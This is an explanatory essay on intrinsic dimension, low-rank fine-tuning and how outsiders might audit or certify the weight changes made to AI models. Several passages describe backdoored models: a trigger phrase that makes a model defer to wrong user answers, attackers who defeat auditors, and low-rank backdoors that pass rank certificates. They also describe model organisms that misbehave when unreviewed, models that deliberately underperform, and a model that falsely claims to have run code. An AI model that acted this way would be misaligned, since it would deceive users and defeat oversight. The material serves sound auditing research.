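# What the low intrinsic dimension of training implies for verifying and auditing changes to AI models

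## What is a weight difference, and what would it mean to audit or verify one?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and further training changes them. After releasing an AI model, developers usually train it further and publish the new version. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other.

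Auditing a weight difference means working out what the extra training did and whether any of it was unwelcome. Verifying one means checking a specific claim about it, such as that the developer left certain layers unchanged. A language model has billions of weights, and further training can change all of them, which makes both tasks look difficult. But researchers have repeatedly found that training can succeed while adjusting far fewer numbers than the network has weights. The smallest number that suffices is the *intrinsic dimension* of the training task. If a change to a model is in some sense small, an outsider may be able to interpret it, or a developer may be able to prove something about it with little computation.

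### Weights and fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model turns text into lists of numbers, and each matrix W multiplies a list *a* to produce a new list W*a* for the next step. During training, a computer works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the model's error on an example, adjusts all the weights at once, and repeats this with new examples.

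Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained in the usual sequence, with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) followed by several rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training with a narrower aim (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them (for example, on whether a sum is correct), and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Any of these methods is called *full fine-tuning* when it can change every weight.

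The *base model* in a comparison is the earlier, trusted version. It need not be the pretrained model. The right base for seeing what reinforcement learning added is the model from just before it began. This comparison requires the developer to publish intermediate versions, as the Olmo team did. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses stage-by-stage releases of OLMo 2 and another open model, Apertus, in the same way. Many developers publish only the final model.

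### The difference, one matrix at a time

The *weight difference*, written ΔW, is the new matrix minus the base matrix. As Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out, it has a direct meaning. Both matrices multiply their input, so for any given input *a* the new output differs from the old by exactly ΔW*a*. (Deeper in the network the inputs have shifted too, so the effects compound.)

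A toy case with two-by-two matrices shows the vocabulary at work:

$$\Delta W = \begin{bmatrix} 13 & 2 \\ 5 & 12 \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 1 & 7 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) are not multiples of each other, so the rank here is 2, the maximum for a 2×2 matrix. If one row were a multiple of the other, every output would fall on a single line and the rank would be 1.

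Rank counts a faint direction the same as a strong one, which is often unhelpful. The *singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces and orders them by strength. Feed the list (1, 1) into ΔW and out comes (3, 9). Feed in (1, −1) and out comes (3, −1). The two inputs are at right angles to each other and so are the two outputs, and that property makes them the *singular directions* of ΔW. The *singular value* of each is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. The first input has length √2 and its output √90, a factor of √45, or about 6.7. For the other the factor is √5, about 2.2. The matrix is the sum of the two corresponding pieces:

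$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

*Stable rank* takes the strengths into account. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This difference has rank 2, but its stable rank is (45 + 5)/45, or about 1.1, because one direction accounts for 90% of its squared size.

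The stronger piece has rank 1 but changes all four weights, so a low-rank change is not necessarily a change to few weights. A rank-1 change can also have no effect on the output for some inputs and a large effect for others. This piece maps the input (1, −1) to (0, 0), because 1.5 − 1.5 and 4.5 − 4.5 are both zero, but it maps (1, 1) to (3, 9).

The stable rank of a real matrix is hard to interpret without knowing what pure noise would give. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) gives the value for a random matrix with m rows and n columns as roughly mn/(√m + √n)², which is 1,024 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. A stable rank of 300 in a matrix of that size is therefore well below the noise value, even though it may sound like a change spread across many directions.

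### How much smaller a low-rank change is

The width of 4096 is realistic because the 7-billion-weight OLMo models pass lists of that length between layers, according to the architecture table in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). A matrix that maps one such list to another has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may change every one.

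Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change from the start. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze the base matrix and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as ΔW. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the rank of BA cannot exceed 8, whatever the training data. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 at a width of 4096 as its example. Each thin matrix then holds 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix. At two bytes per number, storing the change takes 131 kilobytes instead of about 34 megabytes. The saving shrinks as the rank rises and disappears at rank 2,048, where the two thin matrices together hold as many numbers as the full one.

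The pair of thin matrices is called a *LoRA adapter*. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a developer must store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A developer can also add BA to the base weights and publish only the sum. Someone without the base model then sees an ordinary full-sized matrix, but someone who has it can subtract the base weights and find that the difference has, up to rounding, only as many non-zero singular values as the adapter's rank.

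### What a hash or a signature settles

The standard way to check a file is to compute a digest from its bits, regardless of what the numbers in it mean. A hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of a few hundred bits. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that it be infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, and any change to the input will very probably change the digest. If the digest of a downloaded model matches the published one, the user can be confident of having the published weights, bit for bit. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a single list of the digests of all a model's files.

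A valid signature shows who signed the model and whether it has changed since, but not how large any change is. Flipping one bit of one weight alters the digest as thoroughly as retraining the entire model, so comparing digests can't distinguish the two. CoSAI also acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A producer can attach signed statements about test scores or training data, but these are only as trustworthy as the producer.

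Honest processing also breaks the match. Many people run models in quantized form, with each weight rounded to about four bits so that the model fits on a home computer, and usually someone other than the original developer does the rounding. The developer's signature covers only the original file. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a converter's signature on the new file proves only where it came from, since a cheating converter can validly sign a tampered file. A third party can check the conversion by repeating it and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one popular format and found that none had recorded everything needed to do this, because none gave the software environment of the conversion. They then supplied two missing settings for four of the repositories, and seven of eight files came out identical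 to the last bit. Exact checking can therefore work for a mechanical step like rounding if someone records how it was done, but it doesn't help when the step was meant to change the model's behaviour.

### Describing, detecting, certifying

For a fine-tuned model the digests always differ, and an auditor has to ask something more specific.

The most open-ended job is to *describe* what the change does. Fixed benchmarks are a poor tool for this, as *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) notes, because they measure only what somebody chose in advance and may miss the interesting changes. Researchers therefore compare the two models directly, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls *model diffing*. Zhong and Raghunathan need both sets of weights but none of the training data. They take the strongest singular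 directions of each ΔW and look for what activates them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do not need the weights. They run both models on ordinary text, compare the scores each gives to every possible next token, and collect the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised. Description remains hard. In one exercise that Kocher and colleagues recount, auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed at certain tasks, and classified one of the five correctly.

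None of this requires trusting the developer's account of the training, but it does require the right base model, and it is possible to use the wrong one by honest mistake. Altaf found that the weights of the published supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with those of the main published version of its base. The similarity is near 1 for a model and its descendant. The real ancestor appears to have been a checkpoint on a separate branch (similarity 0.995). The meaningless difference between the unrelated pair had almost the same stable rank as the genuine one, so stable rank alone would not have revealed the mistake.

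*Detecting* a harmful change is a narrower job. The usual test case is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Finding this backdoor by testing would require guessing the phrase. Khilar's auditor instead has the suspect weights, the base model and about five harmless fine-tunes of that base, which show what normal differences look like. The auditor must trust the base and those fine-tunes, and gets a best guess that is sometimes wrong, how often depending on the developer. An *adaptive developer*, who makes the change knowing which checks it will face, is much harder to catch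 than a careless one, and in Khilar's experiments some such attackers defeat the auditor.

*Certifying* means establishing that a change kept to a limit fixed beforehand, say a rank of at most 4 in every matrix. An auditor with both sets of weights can do this with a subtraction and a singular value decomposition. For cases where the developer will not show the weights, Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose that the developer publish a *commitment* to each set, a short cryptographic value that resembles a digest with random numbers mixed in. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define a commitment by two properties. It reveals nothing about the weights, and its maker cannot later pass off different weights as the ones behind it. The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which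 convinces the auditor that the change between the hidden weights stays within the limit and reveals nothing else about them. The auditor needs the two commitments, the stated limit and the proof, but not the weights or the training data. The auditor must still trust the cryptography, the public source of randomness and that the base-model commitment is to the right model. Shang and Chen state explicitly that the proof certifies nothing about the model's behaviour.

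### Three claims about small changes

The idea that low intrinsic dimension makes weight differences easier to audit and verify depends on three separate claims. Writers often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a developer *could* train a model well by adjusting only a few numbers. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* experiments, for example, adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If this holds widely, a customer or regulator could require adapters of a stated rank with little loss of performance.

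Another claim is that ordinary training *uses* few dimensions. This does not follow from the first. Many settings of a large network's weights do a job equally well, and even if a few adjustments can reach a nearby one, an unrestricted training run may end at another. The two claims are easy to confuse. Hu and colleagues, introducing LoRA, cite earlier work as showing that trained models "in fact reside on a low intrinsic dimension", and hypothesize that the change in weights during fine-tuning has low rank too. LoRA's success does not test this hypothesis, since LoRA forces the rank to be low. But an auditor examining a model that somebody has already fine-tuned in full needs the claim about ordinary training to be true.

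The last claim is that a change made of few numbers is a small or safe change in behaviour. Shang and Chen rely on a version of this when they write that backdoors typically need larger, higher-rank or denser changes than harmless fine-tuning does. But they also warn that a small shift in the weights can have a disproportionate effect on what the model does, which makes it hard to rely much on their first statement. The two-by-two example gives another reason to doubt the claim, because its rank-1 piece did nothing to one input and a great deal to another, which is roughly what a backdoor has to do. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on backdoored models that included several made by other researchers with LoRA, so low-rank backdoors already exist, and a certificate of low rank would pass them.

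## How few adjustable numbers does training need?

The claim that a few numbers *could* suffice is the easiest of the three to test. An experimenter removes most of a network's freedom to change and checks whether training still works. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for these experiments, and Hu and colleagues later drew on its results when designing LoRA.

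### Training inside a random slice

Write all D weights of a network as one long list θ. Ordinary training starts from some list θ₀ and may move to any other list of D numbers. Li and colleagues allowed only moves of the form

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here z is a list of d numbers, and P is a table with D rows and d columns. The researchers filled P with random numbers before training and never changed it. Each column of P specifies a change to every weight in the network, and the matching entry of z sets how much of that change to apply. At the start z is all zeros, so the network begins at its initial weights θ₀. Training then calculates how the error responds to each entry of z and adjusts only those d entries, which moves all D weights.

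The experimenter repeats this with longer and longer z and compares each result with ordinary training of the same network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length d that reaches 90% of the ordinary network's performance. The 90% threshold is a convention, chosen because it gives more consistent measurements. Li and colleagues also tried requiring 100%, but the measured dimension varied widely. Matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly D numbers, and near full performance a tiny change in accuracy shifts the required d a lot.

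The paper illustrates the idea with a problem small enough to solve by hand. It divides 1,000 numbers into ten groups of 100 and requires the first group to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. The numbers have to meet only these ten conditions, so one can change any solution in 990 independent directions and still meet them all, for instance by raising one number in a group and lowering another in the same group by the same amount. Restricted training first succeeds when z has ten entries.

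For real networks nobody can count the constraints in advance, so the sweep has to find them. Li and colleagues obtained these figures for image classifiers trained from scratch:

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
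| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The digit classifier needs 0.4% as many adjustable numbers as it has weights. Making the network bigger hardly changes how many it needs. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added another direction in which a solution could change and still be a solution.

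For the random-label row, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 digit images, so the network had no pattern to find and could only memorise them. An architecture that had needed 750 adjustable numbers for the true labels now needed 190,000, or 3.8 per image. For the ImageNet row, they could not get a reliable estimate, only a lower limit of 500,000, which is already 40% of the network's weights. Neural networks don't automatically have a low intrinsic dimension, so it has to be measured for each task.

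### Pretrained models need fewer

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, and it needs far fewer adjustable numbers. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to the language models of the time. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 adjustable numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for a similar task on pairs of questions, which had about a hundred times as many training examples. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second.

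These values depend partly on the choice of P. Storing a fully random P for d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random P that a computer can apply without storing it in full. When they also let training scale each layer's share of the change, the figure for the sentence task fell from 322 to 207. A better choice of P might lower it further, so they describe their results as upper bounds.

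"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" also investigated why the numbers are so low. It pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily on all six, although the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. Larger models also tended to need fewer adjustable numbers. The evidence on size is weaker because it comes from existing models that also differed in their pretraining. Training one kind of model at many sizes would have taken too much compute.

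Adjusting a few hundred numbers achieves most of the gain from full fine-tuning on these tasks, but the 90% threshold somewhat overstates how much. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. Random guessing on a two-way question already scores 50%, so a model that just meets the target has made only 76% of full fine-tuning's improvement over chance.

### Why a random slice finds a solution

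Training can succeed along randomly chosen directions because many different settings of the model's parameters work well. These settings form a very large region, and the slice only has to meet that region somewhere, rather than hit one particular point.

In three-dimensional space, a randomly placed line almost always crosses a given infinite plane but almost never crosses a given line, because two such flat objects generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for flat solution sets. If the solutions form a flat set of dimension s in the space of D weights, a random slice of dimension d misses them with probability 1 when d is below D − s and hits them with probability 1 otherwise. The threshold D − s is the number of directions that the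 task constrains. Their simplest example has one constraint, that all the weights add up to 1. However many weights there are, almost any direction can be scaled by a single adjustable number to reach a solution.

Real solution sets are not infinite and flat. Araya and colleagues show that if the set is bounded, the smallest slice *guaranteed* to meet it is the entire space, because any smaller slice has some chance of missing it. Under that strict definition, even an easy task would have intrinsic dimension D. Getting a useful number means accepting a small probability of failure or counting near-solutions as solutions, as Li and colleagues do with their 90% threshold.

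In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers repeatedly at each slice dimension d and recorded how often the classifiers reached a given accuracy. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of d. The jump occurred at a larger d when they required higher accuracy, and at a smaller d when they trained the whole network for a few steps before confining it to a slice.

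Their explanation depends on how the low-error region looks from the starting point, θ₀. The directions from θ₀ that lead to the region form a patch on a sphere around θ₀. The patch's Gaussian width measures how far it extends, on average, along random directions, and the square of this width behaves like a dimension. By a theorem of the mathematician Yehoram Gordon, a random slice will very probably miss the patch if d plus the squared width is less than D. If the sum is greater than D, the slice will very probably hit the patch, though strictly this applies only to patches without dents or holes. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer you are to it.

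For a bowl-shaped error surface they turn this into a formula. Suppose the bottom of the bowl lies at distance R from the start, and that along direction i one can move a distance rᵢ from the bottom before the error exceeds the tolerance. Then the required dimension is at most roughly

$$d^* \lesssim \sum_i \frac{R^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

A steep direction, with small rᵢ, adds nearly 1 to the sum, while a flat direction, with large rᵢ, adds almost nothing. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with 100 steep directions at rᵢ = 0.1 and 900 flat ones at rᵢ = 10. Starting at distance 1, the estimate is 99 + 9, or about 108 numbers. Starting at distance 0.1 cuts it to about 50. A looser tolerance also lowers the estimate, because it makes every rᵢ larger. Aghajanyan and colleagues' result may therefore mean that pretraining leaves a model close to good solutions for many tasks at once, though they did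 not measure any such distance.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* that the distance to a solution is not quite enough to predict the threshold. If the solution lies mostly along flat directions, the starting point is already nearly good enough, whereas the same distance along steep directions leaves a lot to correct. Their refined formula uses both direction and distance, and it tracked the measured thresholds more closely where direction mattered. They also found that the transitions depended on the training protocol. The geometry determines whether the slice contains a solution, but an optimiser still has to find it. Larsen and colleagues used the popular optimiser Adam, and they acknowledge that it may have missed solutions their slices contained.

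So a reported intrinsic dimension applies only to a particular combination of model, starting weights, task, tolerance, random map and optimiser. A regulation allowing "no more than 500 adjustable numbers" would be close to meaningless unless it specified all of these. A random slice also needs more numbers than a well-chosen one. When Larsen and colleagues built slices from the main directions of a completed ordinary training run, 20 to 60 numbers were enough for full accuracy.

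### Thirteen numbers

The most extreme result so far comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted adapters smaller than LoRA allows. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million numbers in an 8-billion-weight model, because its thin matrices must be as long as the lists that the model passes between layers. Their method, TinyLoRA, gives each weight matrix W a difference of the form

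$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, cut down to its strongest r directions. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments, so M is a 2×2 matrix that remixes the two strongest input directions and the two strongest output directions. M is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices Pᵢ, and training changes only the weights v₁ to vᵤ. Many matrices in the network can share the same v. If they all share it and u is 1, the whole model has a single adjustable number.

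The change to each matrix therefore has rank at most 2 as well as few adjustable numbers. A change with few adjustable numbers can also have high rank. With the dense random P of Li and colleagues, adjusting even a single number adds a multiple of a random matrix to each W. This change has full rank, and its singular values look like Altaf's noise baseline, so someone inspecting it without knowing P would see no sign that one number produced it.

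Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model made four attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

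A second experiment makes the headline figure look less dramatic. Here they trained on harder problems, from a dataset called MATH, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Adjustable numbers | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 55.2% |

The same untrained model now scores 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, so the gain from training 13 numbers shrinks from 15 points to 3.6. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another team's work, and a different prompt or scoring method could explain the difference between the two baseline scores. If so, much of the original 15-point gain may come from the model learning the answer format the test expects. The six-benchmark average is better evidence. On that average,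 training 13 numbers gives about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%.

Other groups have since used the method. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, applied it to ten models from four families, in some runs adjusting only one to eight numbers. At this scale they could replace reinforcement learning with a program that proposes values for the numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the count to choose the next values. With up to four numbers, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning.

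Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, added programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries, and kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA. They first trained a model with a normal-sized adapter, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it on text that the small version wrote. On mathematics, this earned about 10% more reward than training the small version directly. Good solutions with very few adjustable numbers evidently exist in all four areas, but they are easier to find with help from a larger training run. Because the trained change has such a short description, Zhu and colleagues could also guarantee that, with high probability, accuracy on fresh questions of the same kind is no more than 6–11% below what they measured. The guarantee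 covers only accuracy on the task, not the model's other behavior.

### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of training to how much information the model has to absorb in each. A written solution contains hundreds of words, and supervised training raises the probability of all of them. The data doesn't distinguish words that matter for getting the answer right from words that reflect one author's habits, so the model has to store both. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are mostly noise, and the useful information is in the score. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per answer. Over many answers, whatever helps with correctness consistently correlates with the score, while everything else averages out.

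They offer this as a hypothesis, and it explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, the scores in the GSM8K experiment could carry up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. The scores could have supported an update hundreds of times larger, so something else must explain why 208 bits were enough.

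It also matters which numbers the developer trains. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, froze one of LoRA's two matrices and trained only a chosen set of entries in the other. In supervised training, randomly picked entries usually did almost as well as entries picked for their strong and consistent gradients (the signals that tell training which way to move each number). In reinforcement learning on base models, training random entries barely improved performance. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9.5% to 9.8% on GSM8K with 10,000 random entries, and to 64.2% with 10,000 well-chosen ones, slightly above a complete LoRA adapter. Their measurements suggest that this is because reinforcement learning gradients keep changing direction, so most entries move back and forth with little net change. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, supervised gradients pointed in much the same direction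 from one step to the next (cosine similarity 0.85), while reinforcement learning gradients pointed in unrelated directions (−0.03).

This result differs from TinyLoRA's, even though TinyLoRA also relies on random choices. Sehanobish and Lovering note that Morris and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which answer well enough from the start to get more informative scores. That can't be the full explanation, because Kulkarni and colleagues also got TinyLoRA to work on a Qwen2.5 base model. It probably also matters that a single TinyLoRA number acts on the strongest directions of many matrices at once, whereas a single random entry of a LoRA matrix affects very little. A count of adjustable numbers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each one changes in the model.

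Changing how the answers are written can also greatly reduce the number of adjustable numbers supervised training needs. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the GSM8K problems fixed and varied only the style of the worked solutions, using 14 styles. For each style, they looked for the smallest LoRA adapter that reached a common training accuracy. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, needed 5.2 billion adjustable numbers to learn to give bare answers. This is more than the model has weights, since a full-rank adapter is larger than the matrix it modifies. The model needed 3.9 million with brief explanations and 1.5 million with solutions written as short programs. Adding irrelevant steps to the brief explanations raised the requirement to hundreds of millions or more.

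Styles that needed fewer adjustable numbers also produced models that did better on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. These figures are based on LoRA sizes, so they are not comparable with those from random slices, and the sweep could not detect a requirement smaller than its smallest adapter. But they show that the number needed depends on the training data as much as on the skill. The same arithmetic can appear to need very few adjustable numbers or very many, depending on how much of the reasoning the data spells out.

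### Drawing out what the model already has

Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training changes only the style in which the model uses it, for example by making it write longer answers. This fits their observation that Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case it already had more of the relevant knowledge.

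In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Across tasks and model families, the share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grows. These are best-case results, which Sehanobish and Lovering say came from searching over many training settings and random seeds. The proposed interpretation is that each number helps to locate an ability the model already has, which takes far less information than building the ability. *Bits That Count* (2026) also distinguishes eliciting from teaching, and reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance. By contrast,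 nothing in the network could help with the shuffled digit labels of Li and colleagues, and it needed nearly four adjustable numbers for each label.

If bringing out an existing ability takes fewer adjustable numbers than teaching a new one, then how many a behaviour needs is evidence of whether the model already had it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) bases an auditing test on this. The auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour, briefly trains a random 3–25% of an adapter's numbers on them, and checks how strongly the behaviour appears compared with training the whole adapter. A model that secretly has the behaviour should show it after training a smaller fraction than a model that doesn't.

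The researchers first tried limited training on model organisms, which are models given a known hidden behaviour to test auditing methods. Each of the five models behaved badly, for example by leaving out obvious safety warnings, only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean controls. Limited training distinguished every model from its control, without requiring the auditor to know the trigger.

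The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. After training on 5% of the numbers, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of its full strength. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large prompt search had failed to find in the model, were still at zero.

The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour, at least roughly. In a test on seven models made by another group, examples on a related topic were enough. The auditor also needs a comparison, either a clean model or some unrelated behaviours, and has to try training several different fractions of the model's numbers, because models learn nothing when too few are trained and all learn equally well when too many are. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, but it is the most direct use of these findings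 for auditing so far. The auditor makes a new change to the model and observes how easily the model learns it, without examining a weight difference.

### What unrestricted training is free to do

The researchers imposed the restriction in every experiment here, so none of the experiments tests whether ordinary training uses few dimensions. The toy problem with ten sums shows the difference, because its intrinsic dimension is 10 whatever method is used to solve it.

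If someone solves this problem by ordinary gradient descent, with all 1,000 numbers free, every number in a group receives the same adjustment because each has the same effect on the group's sum. Ten numbers, one per group, therefore describe the entire change, which gives an auditor a simple description, although the ten directions are unrelated to those of any random slice. Someone could also solve the problem by making random changes to all 1,000 numbers and keeping whichever ones reduce the error. But the total change would then include random drift through the 990 directions that the task doesn't constrain, and no short list of directions would describe it.

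A third person could solve the problem by gradient descent, then add 5 to one number in a group and subtract 5 from another in the same group. A test of the sums would not detect the change. In a neural network, moving the weights in a direction that makes no difference on the training examples can still change what the model does with other inputs. Training in a random slice can succeed because the set of solutions is large, which also gives a developer many ways to make other changes.

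## Does ordinary training stay inside a small subspace?

Ordinary training doesn't restrict the weights, so they could move in any of millions or billions of independent directions. If they moved in only a few, and these were the same from one run to the next, an auditor would know where to expect changes. Several groups have looked for such a *subspace*, which lies within the space of all possible weights like a flat sheet within a room. They found low-dimensional structure in the curvature of the error surface, in plots of training runs, in networks' predictions and in collections of finished models, but only some of these findings concern how the weights move.

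### The steepest directions

The gradient gives the slope of the error for each weight, and the *Hessian* is a matrix that describes how those slopes change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the error surface along it. The surface curves sharply along directions with large eigenvalues and very little along those with eigenvalues near zero.

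For networks that sort images into k classes, earlier researchers had found about k large eigenvalues and a great mass of tiny ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient g lies in those top k directions:

$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

In three image classifiers with ten classes each, this fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The subspace spanned by the top ten directions changed little after the first hundred or so steps, while the subspace spanned by the next ten kept changing.

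Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may take place in a tiny subspace. A small gradient step of size η lowers the error by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in ten directions, a step that uses only those ten should lower the error nearly as much. This argument assumes that the error surface is nearly straight over one step, which is least safe to assume in the directions where the surface curves most.

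### Training with and without them

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the conclusion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, until the top directions held 95% of the gradient's length. They then continued training in two ways. One run kept only the part of each step that lay in the top directions, which they recalculated at every step. The other discarded that part and kept the rest.

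The run confined to the top directions stopped improving. The other run learned as well as ordinary training, although it discarded most of every gradient. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when one image classifier was getting 53% of its training examples right and a small language classifier was getting 69%.

Their two-weight example explains how this can happen:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right)$$

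This surface is a narrow valley whose floor slopes gently down along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x, across the valley. But the displacement in x contributes only 0.05 to the error, while the displacement in y contributes 0.5, which a run that moves only in x cannot remove.

Random batches keep the weights from settling on the floor. In the example, each step randomly uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy. With a step size of 0.0001, this shifts x by 0.01 in one direction or the other when y is 1, and most of the next gradient acts to reverse that shift. When Song and colleagues switched a real network from random batches to the full training set, the alignment with the top directions vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. With large step sizes, the alignment appeared even without random batches, but training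 in the top directions alone still failed.

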